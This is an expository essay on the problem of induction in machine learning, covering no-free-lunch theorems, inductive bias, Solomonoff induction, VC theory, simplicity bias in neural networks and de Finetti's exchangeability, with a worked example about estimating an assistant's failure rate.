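The values $P(f)$ describe the world and the values $\text{err}(A, f)$ describe the algorithm. An algorithm does well if its errors are low where $P(f)$ is high. Summed over all rules $f$, the errors on unseen cases are the same for every algorithm, so an algorithm that beats chance under some rules must do worse than chance under others. Wolpert adds that showing $P$ is uneven does not help justify an algorithm, because an uneven distribution might favour a rival. The algorithms' errors are also equal when averaged over all possible distributions $P$.

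Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this last average makes the same assumption one level up, since it counts all distributions equally. They also question what the probability of a learning situation means. If it is a degree of belief, nobody is obliged to hold the uniform one. If it is a physical chance, Wolpert would have to show that learning problems have such chances. These objections defeat the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but not Wolpert's more modest point that anyone who expects an algorithm to do well needs a reason to think it suits the problem.

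### Why every method needs a bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker statement that doesn't involve a distribution over situations. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well.

A textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David gives a version with a short proof. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and the sample covers at most half of them. Averaged over all labellings, an algorithm gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its average error over all inputs is at least 1/4. The algorithm's expected error must therefore be 1/4 or more on at least one labelling. Another algorithm that always outputs that labelling makes no errors on it. The proof uses the uniform average only to show that this particular labelling exists.

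Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves similar results for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Here an algorithm succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, it predicts every digit correctly. Any such sequence consists of a finite beginning followed by the algorithm's own predictions. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so the algorithm succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. An algorithm that always makes the opposite prediction, which Belot calls an evil twin, succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences.

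To do well on at least some problems, then, a method has to favour some answers over others when the data do not decide between them. This preference is called its inductive bias. In many methods, the bias is a restriction on what the method can learn. Convolutional networks, developed for images, apply the same small pattern detectors at every position, so they process a cat in the corner of a picture much like a cat in the centre. As a result, they need much less data if position does not matter, but perform worse if it does.

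A bias can also be a preference that rules nothing out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of fitting a curve with a high-degree polynomial while penalising large coefficients, more heavily for higher powers. This method can produce a very wavy curve if the data require one, but if the points lie on a straight line, it produces the line. Wilson recommends such preferences over restrictions because they work well with both small and large data sets. A preference of this kind still leads to the wrong answer if the true curve is wavy but the sampled points happen to lie on a line.

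### Algorithms that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply to the sceptic is that many standard algorithms need a model as well as data. The user supplies this model, such as a set of candidate classifiers, for each task, and it is the source of the algorithm's bias. It therefore makes sense to ask only whether such an algorithm makes good use of the model it receives, not whether it suits the world in general. The idea resembles Norton's local view of induction, although these algorithms are general rules of inference, which Norton rejects.

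Empirical risk minimisation, for example, takes a sample of size $n$ and a finite set $F$ of classifiers and picks the one with the fewest errors on the sample. Whatever the distribution, its expected risk is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}$$

above that of the best classifier in the set, where $|F|$ is the number of classifiers. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, that is 1.9 percentage points. The opposite algorithm, which picks the classifier with the most errors, has an expected risk within 1.9 points of the worst in the set.

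Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. In the simplified version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald analyse, engineers train $m$ candidate algorithms on half of the $n$ examples and choose the one with the fewest errors on the other half. The expected risk of the result is at most $\sqrt{\ln m / n}$ above that of the best candidate. Anti-cross-validation, which chooses the candidate with the most errors, has an expected risk at most the same margin below that of the worst. For 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the margin is 2.1 percentage points. If the best candidate has an expected risk of 5% and the worst 40%, cross-validation gives at most about 7% and anti-cross-validation at least about 38%.

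This is consistent with the theorem's result that the two procedures tie, because under the uniform distribution nearly all candidates have error rates close to 50%, and the choice between them hardly matters. The two guarantees together imply that cross-validation has the lower expected risk whenever the error rates of the best and worst candidates differ by more than twice the margin, which is 4.3 points in this example. Anti-cross-validation can have the lower expected risk only when the difference is smaller.

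Wolpert also objects that guarantees of this kind hold the unknown truth fixed and average over samples that might have turned up, whereas the engineers have one known sample and do not know the truth. This is a real limitation, much like the one Hacking found in the argument from large samples, but it gives no reason to prefer anti-cross-validation.

The guarantees also rely on the i.i.d. assumption, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. If the correct labels for spam reverse in 2030, the candidate with a 5% error rate on the held-back emails will have a 95% error rate, and the one with 40% will have 60%. Anti-cross-validation would then have chosen the better candidate. Cross-validation is therefore justified relative to both a set of candidates and the inductive hypothesis.

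### The choice of model

A justification relative to a model does not show that the model is a good one. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, where one divides every result by 19 and keeps the remainder. An unknown function gives 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the task is to predict its value for 0. One possible model consists of all functions of the form $a_1x + a_0$, and another of all functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. Each has $19^2 = 361$ members. The first contains $f_1(x) = x$, which fits all three observations and predicts 0. The second contains

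$$f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9,$$

which also fits all three and predicts 9.

The models are the same size, so the same guarantee applies to anyone who chose either one before seeing the data. The guarantee is that the result will be close to the best in the model, but the best may be poor. Most people would find the second model contrived, and Ebtekar and colleagues did build it from the observations. But they point out that the two cases are formally symmetrical without a prior preference for straight lines. If the true function were $f_2$, the first model would be the bad choice.

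Engineers usually defend a model by citing what they know about the subject or the model's success on similar tasks. Both defences rely on induction, so they face the same regress as Norton's local facts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but note that the regress soon leads to assumptions that did not come from machine learning. In their view, the theorems do not deepen Hume's scepticism, because justifying a model is Hume's original problem.

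With deep learning it is harder to say what the model is. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, discuss a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the images in a standard data set random labels. Common networks learned these labels almost perfectly. Such networks can therefore produce so large a set of classifiers that the usual guarantees are uninformative. Yet the same networks do well on new images when the labels are real, so training must tend to select good classifiers from the many that fit the data. The usual explanation is that training favours simple ones, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual classifier's simplicity to good generalisation the way the classical theory does for sets of classifiers.

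### Whether the theorems matter in practice

Some researchers think that engineers can ignore the theorems. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data are nothing like uniformly random data. Random labels are almost always impossible to compress. For a long string of coin tosses, the chance that some program at least 100 bits shorter can reproduce it is at most 1 in $2^{99}$. To test whether real labels can be compressed, the team used trained networks. If a network predicts most labels correctly, a compressed copy of it plus corrections for its mistakes can take less space than the labels themselves. This worked on standard image collections and on most of the tabular datasets they tried, so they could reject the hypothesis that those labels were random with extremely high confidence.

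Goldblum and colleagues also found that one bias can suit very different problems. They turned rows of tables, with data such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into small images in which each pixel stood for a column. Convolutional networks learned to classify these images well, although nearby pixels had no special connection. The researchers conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about how to build models, and that engineers can use cross-validation to make much of the choice. They calculate that even if someone used 20,000 held-back cases to pick the best of 100 million models, there would be a 99% probability that its error on new cases from the same source was within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back cases.

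A related criticism is that some versions of the theorem treat all inputs as equally common. If a few inputs account for most cases, a modest sample will include most of those inputs, and even memorising the answers can work. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that the amount of data that suffices depends on how widely the inputs are spread, and can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. It also proves a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven distributions, so a weaker limit still applies when some inputs are more common than others.

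The compression results are good evidence that the uniform distribution does not describe the data people work with. They do not show that a method can work without a bias, and Goldblum and colleagues do not claim otherwise. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same point about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It attributes their success with text, images and sound to a bias that happens to match the structure of natural data, so that success is not a counterexample to the theorems.

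It is less certain how far this match extends. People had already collected and labelled every data set in the experiments, usually because they thought it contained something to learn. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that some of the order in such data may come from how people gather and classify them. Engineers who expect their next problem to have the same kind of structure are probably right, but they are relying on induction from earlier problems.

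## Whether simplicity can choose among the hypotheses that fit

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, a natural response is to choose the simplest. Philosophers call this advice Occam's razor, after the fourteenth-century friar William of Ockham. It gives the expected answers in the earlier examples, because the straight line looks simpler than the cubic that fits the same three points, and a spam filter that always works the same way looks simpler than one that reverses its labels in 2030.

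There are two ways to defend the advice. One is to claim that the world is simple, so simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Engineers would then know which filter to trust, but this is a claim about unobserved cases, so Hume's argument applies to it. The other is to claim that preferring simplicity is a good strategy for a learner even if the world is complicated. A strategy isn't true or false, but it can be "clever" or "stupid", as the statistician Peter Grünwald puts it in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, and mathematics can sometimes show which.

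### Solomonoff's universal predictor

The most ambitious version of Occam's razor is a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, which can encode any kind of data. It uses a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and the programs are also strings of 0s and 1s.

Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each digit. A particular program of 100 digits then turns up with probability $2^{-100}$, and one of 120 digits is about a million times less likely. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that the output of such a random program begins with the sequence $x$:

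$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}.$$

The sum includes every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, except those that only add unused digits to a shorter program. Given $x$, Solomonoff's method assigns probability $M(x1)/M(x)$ to the next digit being 1. The method keeps long programs that fit the data but gives them much less weight than short ones.

If some program of length $K$ produces the true sequence, the method's total error is finite. The proof is short. That program alone contributes $2^{-K}$ to $M(x)$, however much of the sequence has appeared. Let $a_t$ be the probability that the method gave to the digit that actually came at step $t$. The product of these probabilities never falls below $2^{-K}$, so the sum of the values $-\ln a_t$ is at most $K \ln 2$. Since $1 - a_t$ is never more than $-\ln a_t$,

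$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1 - a_t) \le K \ln 2.$$

For a program of 1,000 digits, the right-hand side is 693. The method can therefore assign the correct digit a probability below one half at most 1,386 times, even if the sequence never ends. A similar bound holds for random sources whose probabilities a program can calculate.

The data do not have to be i.i.d., and the source may change over time. A program that reverses its output in 2030 has to specify the date, but if that takes 30 extra digits, the bound rises by only about 21. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue on such grounds in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction. They also describe a bound on future errors, which depends on how much information is needed to specify the source given the past data. If a source repeats one complicated image forever, the method may make hundreds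 of thousands of errors on the first copy but very few afterwards. This second bound is large if the future will be very different from the past. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the result takes account of the uniformity of nature without assuming it.

That is true of the theorem, but nobody can calculate the bound on future errors without knowing how the sequence continues. The total bound also doesn't restrict when the errors happen, so all 21 extra ones could come just after a release. The method recovers from a change only because it is given the correct digit after every prediction, whereas a company rarely learns the correct answer to each request its assistant handles.

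### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. One universal machine can imitate another if it first reads a translation program, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any sequence by at most a fixed number of digits. This result is called the invariance theorem. But the fixed number depends on the two machines and can be arbitrarily large, because there is no limit to how long the translation program may need to be.

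Goodman's "grue" problem arises again in the choice of machine. On a machine with ordinary instructions, the program for "every emerald is green" is shorter than the program for "every emerald is grue", which must include the time $t$. If "grue" and "bleen" are among the machine's basic instructions, the grue program is shorter. Both programs fit every observation made before $t$, so those observations never change the ratio of their weights, which depends only on the machine.

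Rathmanner and Hutter accept that someone could choose a universal machine to make any continuation of a short sequence look likely. They answer that the choice stops mattering as the sequence grows, and that one can start with a long sequence by putting all existing scientific knowledge first. For a machine chosen in advance and a computable source, the predictions do converge to the right probabilities. But however long the record is, some universal machine gives a high probability to a break in the pattern at the next step. A long record rules out such machines only for someone who already has a reason to consider them unnatural, and Rathmanner and Hutter admit it is hard to agree on what makes a machine natural.

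Even on an ordinary machine, the method can make odd predictions. After a long run of 1s, the probability it assigns to a 0 depends on how simple the number of observations is. It therefore assigns a higher probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093, though the probability is very low in both cases.

It is also doubtful that simplicity makes the method reliable. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the proof of convergence requires only that every computable source have some positive weight. If the true source has weight $w$, the bound is $\ln(1/w)$, whether or not the weights depend on program length. Because there are infinitely many sources and the weights cannot add up to more than 1, most sources must get very little weight under any scheme. Giving short programs the most weight makes the bound smallest for sources that are simple on the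 chosen machine, which helps only if the true source is one of them.

### Incomputability and the assumption of computability

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. Calculating $M(x)$ requires knowing which programs eventually print $x$, and no algorithm can determine this for all programs, because some run forever. A computer can add up the contributions of the programs it has found so far, but it cannot determine how close the resulting prediction is to the correct one.

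In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that rules out any computable replacement with the same guarantee. For any computable method of prediction, a program can run the method, find which digit it gives a higher probability, and print the other one. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never gives the correct digit a probability above one half, so every computable method fails on some computable sequence.

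Defenders regard Solomonoff's method as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching every possible game. No computer can do that, but Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with a partial search. They also cite context tree weighting, an algorithm that efficiently averages over a very large but restricted class of sources. Sterkenburg replies that for any computable method, there is a universal machine on which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. The standard therefore does not favour one practical method over another, and by Putnam's argument every approximation loses the universal reliability that made the standard attractive.

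The guarantee also assumes that the source is computable. No sample can verify this, and none can refute it, because any finite sequence is the output of a program that lists its digits. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the assumption by observing that every physical system we know of is computable. Their better argument, which does not need the assumption, is that if a computable method predicts well on some sequence, Solomonoff's method does nearly as well, even if the sequence is not computable. The total error of Solomonoff's method, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit, exceeds that of the computable method by at most a constant that depends on the length of the computable method's program.

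Sterkenburg compares this result to Reichenbach's defence of induction, that it succeeds if any method does. The result is stronger than Reichenbach's in one respect, because the bound holds at every finite stage and not only in the limit. But Solomonoff's method is not itself computable, so people cannot use it, unlike the methods it is compared with.

### Simple models in learning theory

Statistical learning theory supports a more modest use of simplicity, as a property of sets of hypotheses rather than single ones. For a finite set of classifiers, the guarantee described earlier depends on the size of the set. For infinite sets, the theory uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in all eight ways if the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot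 divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. A set with a low VC dimension is simple in the sense that it can fit few patterns.

VC dimension differs from the number of parameters. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one parameter, $\alpha$, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can separate arbitrarily large collections of points in any way.

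The central theorem of the field, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971, concerns the gap between error on the sample and risk. A sample size exists that makes this gap small for all classifiers in the set at once, whatever the distribution, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. With dimension $d$, sample size $n$ and permitted chance of failure $\delta$, the gap is at most a constant times

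$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this expression is about 0.04 when $d = 10$ and 0.32 when $d = 1{,}000$.

Sterkenburg uses the theorem in a means-ends argument that engineers should keep their set of classifiers simple. They must do so if they want a guarantee that sample error is close to risk. They should want this guarantee because it lets them find nearly the best classifier in the set and see from the sample how good it is.

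This argument does not imply that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. A set of three very complicated classifiers has a low VC dimension and gets a strong guarantee. Simplicity in this sense makes the sample a better guide to how good a classifier is, but the best classifier in a simple set may still be bad. For example, a set that contains only the label-reversing spam filter is as simple as a set can be. Sterkenburg accepts that engineers have to balance the guarantee against what they know about the task, and that modern machine learning often uses sets far too rich for this advice to apply.

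### Trading fit for simplicity

Sterkenburg's 2026 paper on regularisation extends the argument to richer sets. Regularisation means accepting a worse fit to the sample in return for a simpler hypothesis. The paper defends a version called structural risk minimisation, in which engineers divide a rich set into subsets of increasing VC dimension, such as straight lines, then quadratic curves, then cubic ones. The method then chooses the classifier with the smallest sum of sample error and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the classifier's subset.

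One objection to preferring simpler hypotheses is that it works well only if the truth is simple. Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared upper bounds on how much data a learner needs, and found that regularisation had the better bound in a "simple world" and the worse one in a "complex world". Norton argues that an ordering of hypotheses helps only when it matches the facts of the subject.

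Sterkenburg answers that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. For example, with 100 nested sets of VC dimensions 1 to 100 and a sample of 10,000, the error term for choosing the best fit from the largest set is 0.101, ignoring a constant factor. With regularisation, it is 0.057 if the best classifier is in the set with dimension 25, and 0.104 if it is only in the largest set. The engineers therefore nearly halve the error term if they are lucky and increase it by about 2% if they are not. They will probably also find out which case they are in, because bad luck tends to produce a high sample error or a choice from one of the most complex sets, and they can then try another model.

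This gives engineers a good reason to regularise even if they don't believe the world is simple. But it doesn't determine which hypotheses should count as simple, because the same kind of guarantee holds for any sequence of sets the engineers fix before seeing the data. They could put label-reversing filters in the first set and ordinary ones in a later set. The argument also assumes i.i.d. data from a stable distribution, so it cannot support the inductive hypothesis.

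### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Large neural networks seem to succeed without following either piece of advice. The experiment with random labels showed that they can fit almost anything, so the set of functions they can learn is not simple. In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual forms of regularisation, and the networks still did well on new images, though slightly worse.

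Statisticians traditionally took a perfect fit as a warning sign. If noisy labels make even the best possible classifier wrong 10% of the time, a network with no errors on its training data has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between sample error and risk, however much data it is trained on. Yet networks that fit noisy data perfectly can still predict well, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described double descent. As they enlarged a model, its error on new data first fell and then rose, consistent with classical theory, until the model was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that size the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

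The usual explanation is that training favours simple functions. This is a theorem for linear models with more parameters than examples, where gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients. For deep networks, the evidence comes mainly from experiments.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported an early experiment in which researchers gave random values to the parameters of a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. The functions the network produced most often were all simple. However, the researchers could not easily change this bias, so something else about the network might have explained its success.

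Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the strength of a network's bias towards simple functions. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, functions that answer yes or no to each. The team measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. They drew the initial parameters of a ten-layer network at random from either a narrow or a wide range, and found that the wide range weakened the bias.

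They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 combinations until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training data perfectly.

| Learner | Simple target function | Very complex target function |
|---|---|---|
| Network with strong simplicity bias | Good predictions | Poor predictions |
| Network with weaker simplicity bias | Clearly worse predictions | Poor predictions |
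| Random choice among all functions that fit | No better than chance | No better than chance |

Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. That was not enough to offset the number of complex functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra unit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, each extra unit also roughly halved the probability of an individual function, so the two effects cancelled and every level of complexity was about equally likely. In the other network, the probability fell too slowly, so most of the functions it produced were complex. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) conclude in the published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, that networks succeed through this bias together with structure in the data.

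### Explaining success and justifying trust

The experiment is good evidence that a simplicity bias helps to cause good predictions, because the team changed the bias and the predictions changed with it. But the bias helped only when the target was simple. Averaged over all possible targets, the three learners would do equally badly, by the no-free-lunch theorems. Engineers who wanted to rely on a network because of its simplicity bias would need to know that the next task is also simple, by the same measure of simplicity that the bias follows.

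Mingard and colleagues see a similarity between such networks and Solomonoff's method, which might suggest a more general justification. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because every predictor favours sequences that are short in some code. Finding that a network's code resembles a popular compression method identifies the network's bias but doesn't justify it.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the word "simplicity" makes this gap easy to miss, because it suggests that Occam's razor supports explanations of deep learning even though they lack a theorem like the classical ones. Some researchers have calculated informative guarantees for individual large networks by compressing them. These guarantees are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible in a code chosen beforehand, so they too depend on the data having the right structure.

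It would be circular to cite the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple and then use that simplicity to explain the success. More limited claims about particular kinds of data are easier to check. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have specific statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but less suitable for other tasks, such as learning from tables. Such findings can justify using a network for a particular kind of data, assuming that later data of that kind will have the same regularities.

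A held-out test estimates a network's error on later cases from the same distribution equally well whether the function it has learned is simple or complex, so engineers do not need to settle the question of simplicity for those cases. Simplicity would be most useful as a guide to cases unlike those in the test, but there it can mislead. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems which took evolution millions of years to solve are unlikely to have trivial solutions. When a very simple system appears to solve one, even on held-out data, it is probably relying on a superficial feature of the data set that may be missing once the system is in use. The researchers therefore use small networks to detect such shortcuts, and suspect that the data contain one if a network with very little capacity can do a hard task.

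## De Finetti's view that the distribution is an abstraction

Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) rejected the idea that data have a true distribution. Engineers usually assume that one exists, even if nobody can find it, when they ask which of the hypotheses that fit a sample is right. De Finetti held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, so there is no distribution in the world for a sample to identify. He also proved that people with beliefs of a certain kind reason exactly as if they were estimating an unknown distribution, so much of ordinary statistics can be used without assuming that one exists. Whether this answers Hume's problem of induction depends on where those beliefs come from.

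### Probability as degree of belief

De Finetti stated his thesis, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST," in the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability*. The preface, which appears with comments in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, compares belief in objective probabilities to belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. For de Finetti, a probability measures someone's uncertainty, whatever its cause. Someone guessing the 2,001st digit of π can reasonably give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of 1/10, even though π is not random and a computer could calculate the answer.

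De Finetti's slogan rested on his view that a notion is only a word until people know how to check statements that use it. He stated this view in *Foresight*, an essay published in French in 1937, in a passage that Suppes quotes in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*. De Finetti's example was simultaneity, which seemed perfectly clear until Einstein asked how anyone could establish it with light signals.

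Probability has to meet the same demand, so de Finetti measured it by bets. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the company's assistant answers the next request acceptably. A person who considers 90 cents a fair price, whether buying or selling, has a degree of belief of 0.9. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes another method, in which forecasters lose the squared difference between the probability they announce and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who believes 0.9 expects to lose 0.09 by announcing 0.9, 0.10 by announcing 1, and 0.25 by announcing 0.5, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by announcing what they believe.

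These beliefs need only be coherent, meaning that no combination of bets at a person's own prices guarantees them a loss. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket on success and 60 cents for a ticket on failure is incoherent, because the two tickets together cost $1.20 and always pay exactly $1. Coherent prices obey the usual rules of probability. De Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, tells people to take account of symmetries, frequencies and analogies, but he thought that no rule turns such facts into a uniquely correct probability.

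A bet also needs an outcome that somebody can observe. People can settle a bet on whether the next answer is acceptable, but not on whether the requests come from $P$. Fortini and Petrone explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that de Finetti therefore gave probabilities to unobservable parameters only as a step towards probabilities for observable events.

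### Beliefs in which order does not matter

Statisticians often describe a series of trials as independent, with an unknown constant probability of success. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, de Finetti (1951) rejects every part of that description. He holds that a probability is a person's own belief, so it cannot be unknown to that person. The trials are also not independent for someone who expects to learn about the next result from the earlier ones.

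His replacement was exchangeability. A person's beliefs about $n$ trials are exchangeable if

$$\Pr(X_1 = x_1, \ldots, X_n = x_n) = \Pr(X_1 = x_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, X_n = x_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every reordering $\sigma$ of the results. With three requests, success-success-failure, success-failure-success and failure-success-success must all have the same probability. This greatly simplifies a person's beliefs. According to Poirier's count, a full set of beliefs about 100 trials with two outcomes takes $2^{100} - 1$ numbers, or about $10^{30}$, while exchangeable beliefs take 100.

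The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn in which the draws are exchangeable but not independent. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Whoever draws a ball returns it and adds another of the same colour. The probability of drawing red, red, black is $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac14 = \frac1{12}$, and the probability of red, black, red is $\frac12 \times \frac13 \times \frac24$, which is also $\frac1{12}$. The order of the colours doesn't affect the probability, but each red ball drawn makes the next draw more likely to be red.

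### The representation theorem

De Finetti's theorem applies to exchangeable beliefs about a sequence that can continue without end. For trials with two outcomes, it states that there is exactly one distribution $F$ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every $n$ and every series of results with $s$ successes,

$$\Pr(X_1 = x_1, \ldots, X_n = x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^s (1-\theta)^{n-s}\, dF(\theta).$$

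The right-hand side is the formula a statistician would write for drawing a coin at random from a bag in which the biases $\theta$ occur in the proportions given by $F$, and then tossing it $n$ times. The person's beliefs are therefore a mixture of i.i.d. distributions.

An outline of the proof shows where the mixture comes from:

1. Consider a much longer series of $N$ trials. If the person learned that it contained $M$ successes, they would regard every order of those successes and failures as equally likely.
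2. To them, the first $n$ results would then be like draws without replacement from an urn of $N$ balls, $M$ of which are marked "success".
3. If $N$ is far larger than $n$, removing a few balls hardly changes the urn, so the draws are nearly independent, with a probability of success of $M/N$.
4. The person does not know $M/N$, so they average over their beliefs about it. As $N$ grows, the approximation becomes exact.

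The "unknown probability" $\theta$ is therefore the long-run proportion of successes, and $F$ is the person's uncertainty about that proportion. For whole requests, the "unknown distribution" is likewise the long-run frequencies of each kind of request. Poirier calls $\theta$ a "mathematical fiction". Anyone with exchangeable beliefs must expect the frequencies to converge, but the actual frequencies may never do so.

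In Pólya's urn, for example, the draws have exactly the probabilities that the formula gives when $F$ is uniform, as if someone had picked a bias at random and used it for every draw. But nothing in the urn corresponds to that bias, because the urn's contents change after every draw.

The theorem does not prove that objective chances are unreal, so de Finetti's capitalized claim that probability does not exist goes further than his mathematics. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, a forum essay that defends his approach, claims only that people can do without objective chances in ordinary statistical reasoning. When readers objected that quantum mechanics may involve real chances, its authors agreed that some versions of the theory do.

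### Three forecasters

Suppose three people watch the assistant answer 100 requests, 90 of them successfully, and each must then give a probability that it will succeed on the next one.

Anna has exchangeable beliefs with a uniform $F$, so her probabilities match those of Pólya's urn. After 90 red draws and 10 black ones, the urn would hold 91 red and 11 black balls. She therefore gives the next success a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89, the same value as Laplace's rule of succession gives.

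Ben regards the trials as independent, each with a probability of 0.5, so his forecast is still 0.5 after he sees the results. His beliefs are exchangeable too, because every series of 100 results has the same probability for him. For him, $F$ puts all its weight on $\theta = 0.5$. Learning therefore requires some uncertainty about $\theta$ as well as exchangeability.

Clara agrees with Anna about the first 100 requests but believes that the pattern reverses after that. Her beliefs are exchangeable about a different outcome, defined as a success in the first 100 requests or a failure in any later one. That outcome has happened 90 times in 100, so she gives it a probability of 91/102 on the next request. There it would be a failure, so her probability of a success is 11/102, or about 0.11. In *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, Schwarz constructs beliefs of this kind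 about ravens, using invented colour words modelled on Goodman's "grue".

All three forecasters are coherent. If Anna buys a one-dollar ticket on success from Clara for 50 cents, each expects to gain 39 cents. One of them will lose 50 cents, but neither has made a mistake that a bookmaker could exploit without knowing the outcome. The table shows all three sets of forecasts if the assistant continues to succeed 90% of the time.

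| Forecaster | After 100 trials | After 200 trials | After 1,100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clara | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Anna's starting point is not privileged either. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, gives a general rule of succession,

$$\frac{s + a}{n + a + b},$$

in which $a$ and $b$ act like successes and failures that the person has already counted before the first trial. Anna has $a = b = 1$. Someone with $a = b = 50$ would say 140/200, or 0.70, after the same 100 trials. De Finetti denied that a uniform $F$ expresses a lack of opinion. Not knowing the temperature, he wrote, is different from believing that it is zero degrees, and there is also the question of whether that means Celsius or Fahrenheit.

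### The inductive hypothesis as a belief

Anna differs from Clara only in judging request 101 to be exchangeable with the first 100. This judgement is the inductive hypothesis, restated as a belief about cases instead of a claim about their source. It is a premise of de Finetti's theorem, which states what follows from it.

The restatement changes what the company's test result means but hardly affects the numbers. If the engineers judge the 10,000 test requests exchangeable with the 10 million later ones and start from a uniform $F$, they should expect about 1.01% of the later requests to fail, and be 95% sure that the share will be between about 0.8% and 1.2%. The standard error gave the same interval. But if de Finetti was right, the company's 1% estimates the share of later requests that will fail, which somebody will be able to count, rather than a hidden property of $P$. The interval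 describes how sure the engineers are about that share.

The engineers may not be certain of exchangeability. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that users' habits will change on the day of release and raise the failure rate to 5%. Their expected failure rate is then $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 1.4\%$, or 140,000 failures. Running a larger test before release would not alter the 10% figure, because no test before release can detect such a change.

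De Finetti proposed a weaker condition for cases that are similar but not interchangeable. Beliefs are partially exchangeable if order doesn't matter within each type of case, although the types may differ. Huttegger's examples are tosses of two different coins and medical trials with men and women. The engineers could treat short and long requests, or test and live requests, as two types. How much they can learn about live requests from the test depends on how closely they believe the two failure rates are linked, and they have to decide that before any live requests arrive.

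Accounts differ on where such judgements should come from. Andrew Gelman and colleagues, in a textbook Poirier quotes, write that in practice "ignorance implies exchangeability", since a person who cannot tell cases apart has no reason to treat them differently. Huttegger reads de Finetti as holding the opposite, that the judgement presupposes knowledge of the situation. De Finetti's view suits the company better, because its engineers can tell the cases apart by whether a request came before the release or will come after it.

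They would ignore that difference because of facts such as stable contracts and unchanged software, but the formula does not include these facts. Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007), in *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, count this as a weakness of de Finetti's method. The method starts from a judgement of exchangeability and leaves the grounds for that judgement to informal discussion, although in science those grounds are often the most important part of the reasoning.

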